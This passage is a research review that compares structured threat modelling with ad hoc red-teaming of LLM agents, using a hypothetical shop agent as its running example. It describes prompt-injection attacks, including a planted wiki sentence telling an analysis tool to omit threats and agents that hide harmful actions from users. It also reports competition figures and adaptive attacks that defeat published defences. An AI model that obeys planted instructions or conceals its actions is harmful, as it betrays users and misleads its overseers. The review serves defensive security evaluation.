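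A related pilot, *New experimental design to capture bias using LLM to validate security threats* (2024), points to a possible cause. ChatGPT rated bogus threats as realistic even when the stated assumptions ruled them out. In effect, it accepted whatever threat it was shown, while a reviewer needs to be skeptical. Both pilots used models that are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A team can check its own model by including a few threats that the team knows are impossible.

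Mbaka and Tuma intended the pilot as preparation for an experiment with practitioners. In a later, larger experiment on the diagrams, reported in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 98 students judge real and fabricated threats. The students found data flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between components. But the data flow diagrams had no significant effect on how well the students judged the threats. The experiment tested only the review of threats, so a diagram may still help people find them.

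### The missing hours

None of the figures so far includes the time people spent preparing the input, merging duplicates and reviewing the results. An example with invented numbers for the shop shows why that time matters. Suppose the team spends two hours describing the agent, and a model returns 80 candidate threats. Merging duplicates takes a minute per candidate and leaves 30, which take ten minutes each to review. If half of the 30 are valid, the team has spent 120 + 80 + 300 = 500 minutes to find 15 valid threats, or about 33 minutes each.

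The students who analysed the newspaper's system without a model also took 33 minutes to find a valid threat, and more than an hour including the write-up. The shop would therefore save about half the time, mostly on writing. The shop's time per valid threat would fall to 23 minutes if a review took only five minutes, and rise to 50 minutes if only ten of the 30 candidates were valid. The time needed to recognise a wrong answer matters far more than the price of the model.

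*From Hype to ROI* (2026) includes the effort of correcting wrong output as a separate term, the "rework penalty", in an economic model of security operations, the daily work of handling alerts and incidents. The penalty is zero if analysts recognise a wrong answer immediately. According to the paper, existing evidence on time savings doesn't isolate this effort. The paper cites a trial in which analysts worked 22 to 26 per cent faster with a language model, but experts took about 26 per cent longer on one of the tasks. Experts may therefore save the least time when reviewing a list of threats, although they are the best qualified to do it.

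*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark based on the work of professional threat analysts, records how much time and how many tokens a model uses, along with its factual accuracy. In triage, where analysts decide which reports deserve attention, the four models it tested had strong recall but low precision. A similar study of misuse cases would have to record reviewers' hours as well, because the model's time and token use doesn't include the work of sorting through its irrelevant suggestions.

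### Threats that no catalogue contains

A model that has read the public catalogues can reproduce them for a team that hasn't. The studies of generated threats can't show whether it can also find a threat that depends on one system's tools and permissions. Jafari and colleagues took their weaknesses from a public catalogue, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy took their threats from published literature and standards. Batista's reference was specific to one application, but the scores don't separate unusual threats from familiar ones. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* comes closest, reporting that models identified some plausible threats missing from the validation data, though their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. But those threats may still be in public catalogues, and being plausible doesn't show that they are valid.

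As with the adapted methods, a fair test would use unpublished attacks on a real agent. The researchers would give a model the agent's design from before the attacks and count how many of the attacks it found. For the shop, the model would have to identify that a customer's mail server can send text to the agent through an error message. It would need a description that includes the fact that the email tool passes on such messages, and a team that has thought to write this down has already done part of the elicitation.

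### When the tool reads a stranger's document

A model that reads design documents is itself exposed to prompt injection, one of the threats it is supposed to look for. This is an inference from how such tools work, not from a reported attack. *ASTRIDE*, for example, puts the vision-language models' findings directly into the prompt for the model that writes the final list. An instruction in a diagram label could influence the vision-language models and, through their findings, the model that writes the list.

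Design documents often include text from outside the team, such as a supplier's manual, comments on a ticket or an open-source project's description. At the shop, the contractor who can edit the wiki might also be able to edit the page that describes the agent. He could add a sentence saying that security staff have already approved the wiki connection and that the analysis should leave it out. Reviewers would be unlikely to notice, because they check only the threats on the list.

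An analysis tool with internet access would also meet all three of Willison's conditions, since it would read confidential designs and untrusted text and could send information out. The team can avoid this by giving the tool no internet access and no tools of its own. Guarding against omissions is harder. The team could add a component with a known flaw to the description and see whether the tool reports it, but this check would miss an instruction to omit only threats involving the wiki.

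## What does ad hoc red-teaming find in agents, and at what cost?

The shop's team could not determine on paper whether its model would follow instructions planted in a wiki page. A tester with a running agent can find out in minutes, and may also find a weakness nobody had thought of. Researchers have published figures on more than two million attempts to attack agents. Most of these attempts come from competitions in which the organisers had already chosen the attacker's goal, and sometimes the channel too. The figures are therefore better evidence of how readily models follow attackers' instructions than of what testers find when nobody tells them where to look.

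### From a hunch to a shared attack

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, so they concern chatbots rather than agents. The participants' accounts suggest a loop of four steps:

1. The tester explores, often out of curiosity, by asking whether the model would do some particular thing.
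2. The tester notices a weakness, such as a reply that goes further than the developer would want.
3. The tester varies the attempt by rewording it, inventing a different setting or starting a new conversation. One participant could spend an hour or two on this without having planned to.
4. The tester shares the result in a group chat or on social media, where others adapt it.

Participants relied heavily on intuition and mostly decided what to test while they were testing. Apart from the professionals, most estimated spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. An attack that worked one week might fail the next because the developer had updated the model. General strategies, such as persuasion or role play, kept working longer than particular techniques.

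Most participants kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess". The lack of records matters most for failed attacks. Successful attacks tend to be saved as screenshots, but without a record of the failed ones, nobody can tell later whether a weakness is absent or was never tested for.

One participant did work systematically, listing 10 to 20 ways of attacking a model, crossing them with attributes such as age and gender, and testing the combinations. The shop's team did much the same with its table of channels and tools.

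Practice has become more organised since then, at least among researchers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged their work by attack success rate, diversity and "coverage", meaning how much of that space their prompts reached. This coverage does not measure recall, because there is no list of real threats to compare against.

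The participants' choice of starting point also limited what they could find. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, not longer conversations. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its categories of harm too, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming. One participant, unlike the others, chose his data only after asking what the application was for, such as whether it was an insurance company's customer agent. Most of the participants were academics, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had excluded work on security exploits, so professional testers of agents may well work differently.

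*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a Microsoft team that emulates real attacks against whole systems instead of testing models in isolation. Its testers need to know what a product can do and what people use it for, and they guide their operations with a threat model ontology, a fixed set of concepts for describing threats. The team's experience with more than 100 products is therefore evidence for attacking running systems, but not for doing so without a threat model. Even with this preparation, the team acknowledges open questions about how to conduct red-teaming and considers some scepticism about its effectiveness healthy.

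### A flaw in a public story generator

One of Inie and colleagues' participants described an injection flaw in a website that wrote illustrated children's stories. When a visitor asked for a story, for instance about a princess who meets a frog, a language model wrote both the story and the prompts for an image generator, and the site displayed the resulting pictures.

The participant heard about the site from someone else and saw that a visitor's text could change what the model sent to the image generator. He explained the attack to that person, who tried it, and the site produced pictures of people being beheaded.

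The participant found the flaw without a long search because they already knew the general weakness and recognised the conditions for it. The attack also left no doubt about the harm. An analyst could have written the misuse case in advance, with a visitor as the misuser and the site's young readers as the victims, but the operator might have dismissed it as far-fetched. However, the demonstration put violent pictures on a children's website. Testers can avoid such damage by working on a copy of the system, if they have access to one.

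The consequences are more serious when the system has private data and a way to send it out, as in EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Each component may work as designed during such an attack. A tester who attacks the assembled system can still find the problem, because this tests the components together, and the tester doesn't need to know how they all fit together.

### Two large competitions

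Competitions add numbers to such anecdotes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents in simulated deployments, for example by trying to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. They could type attacks directly to the agent or plant them in data it would read.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week competition that allowed only indirect injection. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

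| | Competition of spring 2025 | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count towards the main results |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt (calculated) | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two competitions had similar success rates, but models may still have improved between them. The competitions used different models and scenarios, and the second set a harder task by requiring concealment.

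*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a much higher overall rate of 12.7 per cent, because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. The direct and indirect attacks did not always have the same goals, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result supports the shop's decision to treat everyone whose text reaches the agent as a possible misuser.

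In the later competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The scenario rate is more useful to a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker can reach a particular goal. The attempt rate depends partly on how participants used their attempts, because they submitted only about a quarter of them for judging and the rest count as failures.

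Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, like the shop's, at 4.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents that operate a graphical interface and 2.5 per cent for coding agents. Neither competition found a strong link between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, so a team cannot rely on a more capable model for protection. The developers have since released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

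A few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five attack templates that needed only small changes to work in several scenarios. The most versatile, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the first four templates came from a single participant. A company that hires one tester may be lucky enough to get such a person, but the competition results can't be used to predict what an average tester would find.

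The participants could also see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. The contractor in the shop knows the wiki well, but he can't see the customer's email in advance. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve in one turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. An attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better.

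### How often does the model comply?

A model can respond differently to the same input each time, so a single attack attempt can make an agent look safer than it is. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), which uses "agent hijacking" for the effect of an indirect prompt injection. When the institute repeated the attacks, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, according to a summary by Weights & Biases.

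The increase is large, but smaller than it would be if every task had the same risk. If each attempt had a 57 per cent chance of success and all attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in just two attempts would be 1 − 0.43², or about 82 per cent. The observed figure is lower, which suggests that attacks succeeded almost every time on some tasks and repeatedly failed on others. A team should therefore repeat every test and look at the results for each task separately, because an average can hide a task on which the agent nearly always fails.

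The spring 2025 competition produced a similar pattern. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. With one query per target behaviour, the attacks made models break their rules for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours. With ten queries, the share approached 100 per cent for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so a beginner writing new ones would need more attempts.

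Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time. But none of the selected attacks on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Because attackers can prepare elsewhere, a company that monitors its agent for repeated failed attacks may see only one attempt.

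Analysts could not have worked out these differences between models from a design. In a follow-up on agent hijacking a year after the institute's post, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models remained more vulnerable than leading US models. So two agents with identical diagrams, tools and permissions can carry different risks, and only testing the running agents will reveal this.

### When the attacker knows the defence

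Developers often test a defence with a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this test is much too easy because a real attacker will change the attack after seeing it fail. They examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get around a model's safety training. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90 per cent for most of the 12.

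One of their methods automates the tester's habit of varying attacks that almost work. A program keeps a pool of attack texts and selects a few. A language model rewrites them based on earlier results, and the program tries the new versions on the agent, scores them and returns them to the pool. The method makes up to 800 queries per scenario.

The table shows some of the results for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo tasks. The success rate is the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

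| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Markers distinguish trusted text from the rest | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | The software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | A separate classifier looks for injections | 15% | 90% | 39% |
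| PIGuard | A separate classifier looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request reveals tool calls that the untrusted text causes | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard left the agent vulnerable in most scenarios and roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed for its users. A team that used only the fixed attack would still conclude that PIGuard and MELON had solved the problem. The search typically found a working attack after only 13 or 14 queries against the undefended agent and the first two defences, and after 20 against MELON.

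Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the program had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program. A single tester can therefore miss much that a crowd would find, just as a single team missed most of the threats on the experts' lists for conventional software.

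Success rates by attempt can be particularly misleading in such a competition. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of submissions succeeded without the spotlighting defence and 43.7 per cent succeeded with it. This is probably because different people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges, or had learned from earlier ones, rather than because the defence helped the attackers that much. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the average participant as a measure, because many are inexperienced or submit the same attempt repeatedly.

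Nasr and colleagues did not test plan-then-execute designs, in which the agent decides on its tool calls before it reads untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They caution that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But where a design rules out an action, the attacker's wording cannot change that, and a team can establish this without running 800 queries.

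### What testers tend to miss

Red-teaming can miss a threat because nobody tries an attack in the right place. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers marked one injection point in each scenario, such as a product review, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. These were sensible choices, but participants could not look for others. We therefore cannot learn from the 8,648 successful attacks whether a tester would have thought to use the error message from a customer's mail server.

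Testers without such restrictions can try any channel, but they may have little reason to look for an obscure one. Testers motivated by curiosity tend to stay with channels where the model reacts in quick and interesting ways. Prizes can have a similar effect. The spring 2025 competition rewarded participants for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first. Reusing a working template in the next scenario earns more than spending a day on a channel that may lead nowhere. In the later competition, successes against several models rose more steeply after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it.

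Ad hoc red-teaming also can't test a feature that doesn't exist yet, but testers can start before the real tools are connected. In the tool-use scenarios of the later competition, prepared texts or a language model replaced the tools' real responses. The shop could simulate its refund tool this way and test the model before connecting anything to the payment system. But a simulated tool returns only what its author expects. For example, if nobody on the team knows that the email tool passes on a stranger's explanation of a delivery failure, the simulation won't include one.

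Even a successful test can lead a team to fix the wrong thing. Testers usually record the text that worked and the model's response. Both competitions compiled such texts into collections, which are useful for testing new models. But an agent's owner who learns only that a certain wording caused a refund may block that wording. The contractor's attack could appear in such a collection as a sentence from a wiki page, with no mention of who can edit the page or what the agent is allowed to do.

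Nasr and colleagues found that the wording alone provides little protection. One defence they tested, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained on example attacks to resist injections. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for defences in the system's design, such as keeping untrusted text away from decisions about what the agent does next. A tester's report can be useful for such repairs if it also states who supplied the text, which tools the agent used and which permissions made the damage possible.

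Some commentators worry that organisations will treat any red-teaming as sufficient. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed research and recent cases and found much uncertainty about what the term covered. They consider red-teaming valuable but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The competitions give some support to this concern, because a company could truthfully announce that hundreds of people had attacked its agent even if all of them had used the same channel.

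### What the attempts cost

The prize money looks modest for the number of results. It averaged about $2.80 per successful attack in the spring 2025 competition and about $4.60 in the later one, or about $86 per participant in both. Nasr and colleagues offered $14,600 to the seven best participants, plus $200 in each challenge for the shortest successful attack.

These sums don't account for most of the time participants spent. The main results of the two larger competitions include attempts and prizes but not working hours. If every attempt had taken one minute, participants would have spent about 30,000 hours on the first competition and 4,500 on the second. The prizes would then have paid less than $9 an hour, and each successful attack would have taken about half an hour. One minute is an assumption, and some participants may have used scripts, but the estimate shows how much unpaid time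 can go uncounted when cost is measured by a small prize pool. A company that employs its testers has to pay for all of that time, including the time spent on failed attempts.

The organisers also had to design the scenarios, simulate the tools, pay for the models' computing time and judge the results. Judging alone can be expensive. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had helped to run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, and said that hiring people to read them all was not feasible. Automated judges are cheaper, but Nasr and colleagues found that they could be wrong and that attacks could exploit them. The team checked its own automated attacks by hand, and people decided disputed cases in its competition.

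A team also can't infer the cost of finding a new threat from the price of a successful attack, because all 8,648 successes pursued goals that the organisers had written down beforehand. There were more than 200 successes per scenario on average. The later competition cost just under $1,000 in prizes per scenario, and the earlier one about $3,900. For that money, the organisers learned how 13 or 22 models, depending on the competition, responded to a threat they already knew about.

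A small team can test its own agent for far less, since it has only one system and perhaps twenty scenarios. Participants in Inie and colleagues' study spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. That range could be a starting point for estimating the time needed, but it comes from early chatbots and mostly from people who stopped when they had an amusing or surprising answer. Testing an agent also takes time to set up accounts, plant text and restore the data after each run. An automated search reduces the manual work, but 800 queries in each of 20 scenarios would still mean up to 16,000 runs of the agent.

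## Has anyone compared the two directly?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have given the same LLM agent to one team with a structured method and another team that attacked it without a threat model. The nearest evidence comes from penetration tests of conventional software and experiments that add structure to the red-teaming of language models. In all of these, the testers or attack programs worked on finished systems, so the results don't measure what analysts would have found before the systems were designed.

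### Planned and improvised attacks on the same software

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of attacking OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In systematic penetration testing, analysts wrote test cases in advance, based on an OWASP standard that lists security requirements for web applications. In exploratory testing, they made up attacks as they went, using their experience and the results of earlier attempts. Both techniques need a running system, so the comparison holds timing constant and varies only the structure.

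Elder and colleagues also ran two kinds of automated scanner. Scanning the source code found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testing found more severe ones. Each of the four techniques found some that the other three missed. The two manual techniques found at least as many vulnerabilities per hour as the scanners. Elder and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants to find everything should use as many techniques as its resources allow.

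In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021), students found an average of 2.38 vulnerabilities an hour with exploratory testing, more than with systematic testing. But exploratory testing was their last assignment, so they had practised the other techniques first.

These results count against the idea that a written plan always helps. However, the plan came from a general standard for web applications, not from an analysis of who might want a patient's records, so the study is closer to a comparison of a catalogue with a tester's intuition. Collecting the data took four graduate students a combined eleven months of full-time and twenty months of part-time work, which may help explain why such comparisons are rare.

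### Attacking in someone else's role

A persona is one way to bring an attacker's perspective into red-teaming. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, added personas to RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model rewrites harmful requests until a target model complies. RainbowPlus varies the category of risk and the style of attack, but not who is asking. The extended version works as follows:

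1. The program takes a harmful request from a public collection.
2. A language model invents a persona for it. This is either a red-teaming expert with a profession, skills and a motive, or an ordinary user with details such as age, religion and wealth.
3. A judging model scores how well the new persona and the current one suit the request. The program keeps the one with the higher score.
4. The language model rewrites the request from that persona's point of view, and the program sends it to the target.
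5. The judging model decides whether the reply is unsafe.

The researchers can also skip steps 2 and 3 and use a fixed persona they wrote themselves. They measured the attack success rate per attempt. Their diversity score is based on how many individual words the prompts share, and a higher score means less repetition. The table gives averages over six chat models.

| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
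|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist (fixed expert) | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist (fixed expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (fixed user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (fixed user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that explicit motives and goals make attacks more successful, while details about a person's life mainly add variety to the prompts. This would support the persona non grata method, which starts from motives. But the most successful persona, the historical revisionist, set requests in the past, an attack technique that a tester could use without imagining any particular person.

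The diversity score also can't show whether personas reveal more threats, because two prompts may share hardly any words and still exploit the same weakness. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the replies and was one of the six targets, so the success rates depend heavily on one model.

Deng and colleagues then gave an interactive version to 11 practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI in industry. The participants spent about ten minutes rewriting three requests by hand, ten minutes using preset risk categories and attack styles, and thirty minutes writing their own personas and editing the resulting prompts. All of them were surprised by some of the prompts and said they would not have thought of those directions, even though they had written the personas.

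Participants who edited the prompts more tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to succeed less often (−0.68). One participant wrote four personas, made nine further edits and succeeded four times. The participant with the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. Everyone had about half an hour, so writing another persona left less time for editing. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that personas are useless.

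Some participants held back when they wrote a persona in the first person, and went further when they wrote about somebody else. A written description of a misuser might help testers in the same way, by making them feel freer to act less like themselves. But the study can't show how much personas help compared with unaided testing, because the persona session always came last and lasted three times as long as each of the others. Deng and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the order.

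The target was also a chat model, so the attacker could reach it only through the prompt. A persona non grata for an agent has to specify which wiki pages, mailboxes or tools the attacker can reach. Deng and colleagues instead use personas to check whether a model remains safe for different kinds of people. They call a persona's identity "part of the test condition, not part of the threat model".

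### Assigning targets to testers

Testers left to themselves tend to return to weaknesses they know or can exploit easily. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by giving testers instructions that a program assembled from up to five parameters. Each tester received a rule to make the model break, a level of aggressiveness and a use case, such as searching for information, and had to commit to a topic. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group. In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions in 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chat model.

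To assess coverage, Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of STAR conversations with conversations from two earlier exercises that had given testers more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They mapped all the conversations by similarity and divided the map into 20 topics. The STAR conversations looked no more clustered than the others, although STAR's instructions were narrower. About 42 per cent of the STAR conversations fell into two topics, one on racism and one on gender and racial bias, as intended.

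This shows that parameters can direct testers, but not that parameters help them find more kinds of failure. Weidinger and colleagues' map also included real conversations that users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 30 per cent of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with 1 per cent of the STAR conversations. The two freer exercises hardly covered this topic either. Parameters spread testers evenly, but only over the areas that someone has thought to list.

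Neither race nor gender made a significant difference on its own, but testing them in combination showed that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests might have missed this. The shop could similarly assign its testers to combinations of channel and tool.

STAR's claim of "no increased cost" concerns the analysis. Because the program varies the parameters at random, researchers can later compare groups or use cases without collecting more conversations. Testers spent 1,614 hours on attacks and annotators spent 1,622 hours judging them, or about 12 minutes per conversation for each task. The study had no unguided group to compare these hours with. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on previously released datasets instead of a controlled experiment, and that rigid instructions may prevent experts from using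 their expertise.

No controlled test of STAR itself has come to light since then, but Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions more generally in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five texts from real red-teaming exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They then generated 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting instructions and tried them on five chat models. No human testers took part. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

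More detailed instructions did not consistently make attacks more successful. Attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when the instruction named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1 per cent when it named a subtype and 17.3 per cent when it named one specific harm. The final increase came entirely from psychological harm. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, success fell with each added level of detail. Attacks succeeded more often when instructions included worked examples than when they did not (21.7 against 14.4 per cent), but less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1 against 18.7 per cent).

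The last two comparisons are weak because they rest on five texts that also differed in other ways. A misuse case contains both an example of an attack and a definition of the harm, so these figures are a poor basis for predicting its effect. Feffer and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different threats they revealed. Their more useful conclusion is that when an exercise finds few harms of some kind, this may reflect its instructions as much as the model.

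*SIRAJ* (2025) applies structure to agents instead of chat models. For each of 16 agents with tools and each of four risk categories, a language model lists six harmful outcomes, then writes five test cases for each outcome. This resembles structured elicitation because the outcome comes before the attack. The experiment also tests attacker models with and without a prompt that structures their reasoning. But everything is automated, and removing that prompt is different from having people red-team without a list of outcomes.

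### A hypothesis and three hundred prompts

Even if researchers gave the same agent to both kinds of team, they could not compare the teams just by counting results. A threat identified before design is still a hypothesis, while a successful attack demonstrates a threat, and any number of attacks can demonstrate the same one. If a tester writes an instruction for the wiki in 300 different ways and all of them work, the 300 successful prompts demonstrate one threat, which an analyst would have recorded as a single misuse case.

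Attack success rates don't solve the problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. In medicine, they note, nobody would compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. For attacks, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and under what conditions.

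Chouldechova and colleagues call such a specification a threat model. Ad hoc red-teaming by definition has no written threat model, so its success rate has no clear meaning outside the session that produced it. Structured elicitation only identifies threats, so it has no success rate until someone tests them.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses measures that come closer to what a comparison needs. It counts unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time, and also measures severity, the share of false positives in an expert audit, and whether a second trial triggers the vulnerability again. But counting unique vulnerabilities requires a rule for deciding when two findings are the same.

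### Misuser, channel, tool and harm

One possible rule is to record every finding as a combination of misuser, channel, tool and harm. Two findings count as the same threat if all four entries match. A separate column records the evidence, so that a hypothesis and a demonstration can refer to the same threat without appearing equally certain. Here are some of the shop's threats in this form:

| Misuser | Channel | Tool | Harm | Evidence |
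|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Wiki page | Email | An outsider receives customers' details | Hypothesis |
| Contractor | Wiki page | Email | Customers receive a link to a fraudulent website | Hypothesis |
| Any customer | Delivery error message | Refunds | The shop pays an undeserved refund | Demonstration |
| Nobody | Late payment confirmation | Refunds | The shop pays the same refund twice | Hypothesis |

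The first two rows come from a single misuse case, which included the false link among its alternative paths. Counting misuse cases would therefore have understated what the analysts found, and counting prompts would overstate what the testers found. The last row has no misuser, so the comparison can include unintended harm.

The judges need a rule for attacks that use more than one tool, such as recording the tool that completes the harm. The contractor's attack, for example, uses the record tool before the email tool. The judges also need fixed lists of misusers and channels. Otherwise one team's "insider" and another's "contractor" will look like different threats. The list of channels could start from the scheme by Verma and colleagues, which arranges attacks by entry point, from the user's input through external data sources to the training data.

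Red-team reports will often leave out who can write to the channel, so somebody has to work that out. Researchers should count this work as part of the effort of red-teaming.

### Estimating what both teams missed

If both teams count threats in the same unit, researchers can also use the overlap between their lists to roughly estimate how many threats both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

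Suppose elicitation finds 20 valid threats and red-teaming finds 15, of which 5 are on both lists. Elicitation has found 5 of the red team's 15 threats, or a third. If it has also found a third of all threats, its 20 threats imply a total of 60. Chapman's version of the formula corrects for the bias that arises with small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (21 × 16 / 6) − 1 = 55

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of threats each method found, and m is the number both found. Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 distinct threats, or about 55 per cent of the estimated total, which would leave about 25 still to be found.

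The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 14, so the true total could plausibly be anything from the 30 threats already found to more than 80. It also depends on a few decisions by the judges. Matching one more pair would lower the estimate to 47, and matching one fewer would raise it to 66. False reports could also make it too high. If five of the 20 elicited threats were not real and the red team had not reported them, the correct estimate would be about 42.

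Software engineers have used this method for inspections, in which several people look for defects in the same document. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how it helps them decide whether to stop inspecting. If most defects were each found by only one inspector, many more probably remain, whereas a large overlap suggests that few do. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the simplest version needs only three numbers: how many defects only the first inspector found, how many only the second found, and how many both found.

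Unlike inspectors of a single document, analysts with design documents and testers with a running agent may be looking at different things. If an agent had 45 threats, 25 visible only in its design and 20 only in its behaviour, the two teams could never find the same one. If the analysts found 20 and the testers 15, the formula would give a total of 335, more than seven times the true number.

A shared catalogue causes the opposite error. If both teams work through the OWASP list, they will find many of the same threats. With 12 in common instead of 5, the estimate would be about 25, and the 23 distinct threats would seem to be more than 90 per cent of the total, even though both teams might have missed everything that wasn't on the list. Threats that are obvious to everyone also increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

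Chapman's formula allows for one team being better than the other at finding threats, but not for some threats being easier for both teams to find. More elaborate models can partly correct for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) distinguishes four types of model, according to whether some bugs are easier to find than others and whether some testers are better at finding them. However, two lists of threats don't contain enough information to make the correction. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors, so a company with only two teams should treat the result as a warning that threats remain, not as a count of them.

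### Designing a fair test

A direct comparison would need four groups to separate the effect of structure from the effect of timing. Two would work from the design, one using misuse cases and one brainstorming without a procedure. The other two would attack the running agent, one with written misuse cases and one without.

Every team would get the same number of person-hours, including time for reading, setting up test accounts and writing reports. Researchers would balance the groups for experience and otherwise assign people at random. Nobody would take part twice, since a second attempt benefits from the first. Each group would need several teams, because results can vary as widely as they did among the student teams using STRIDE. With six teams in each of the four groups and 24 person-hours per team, the search alone would take 576 person-hours.

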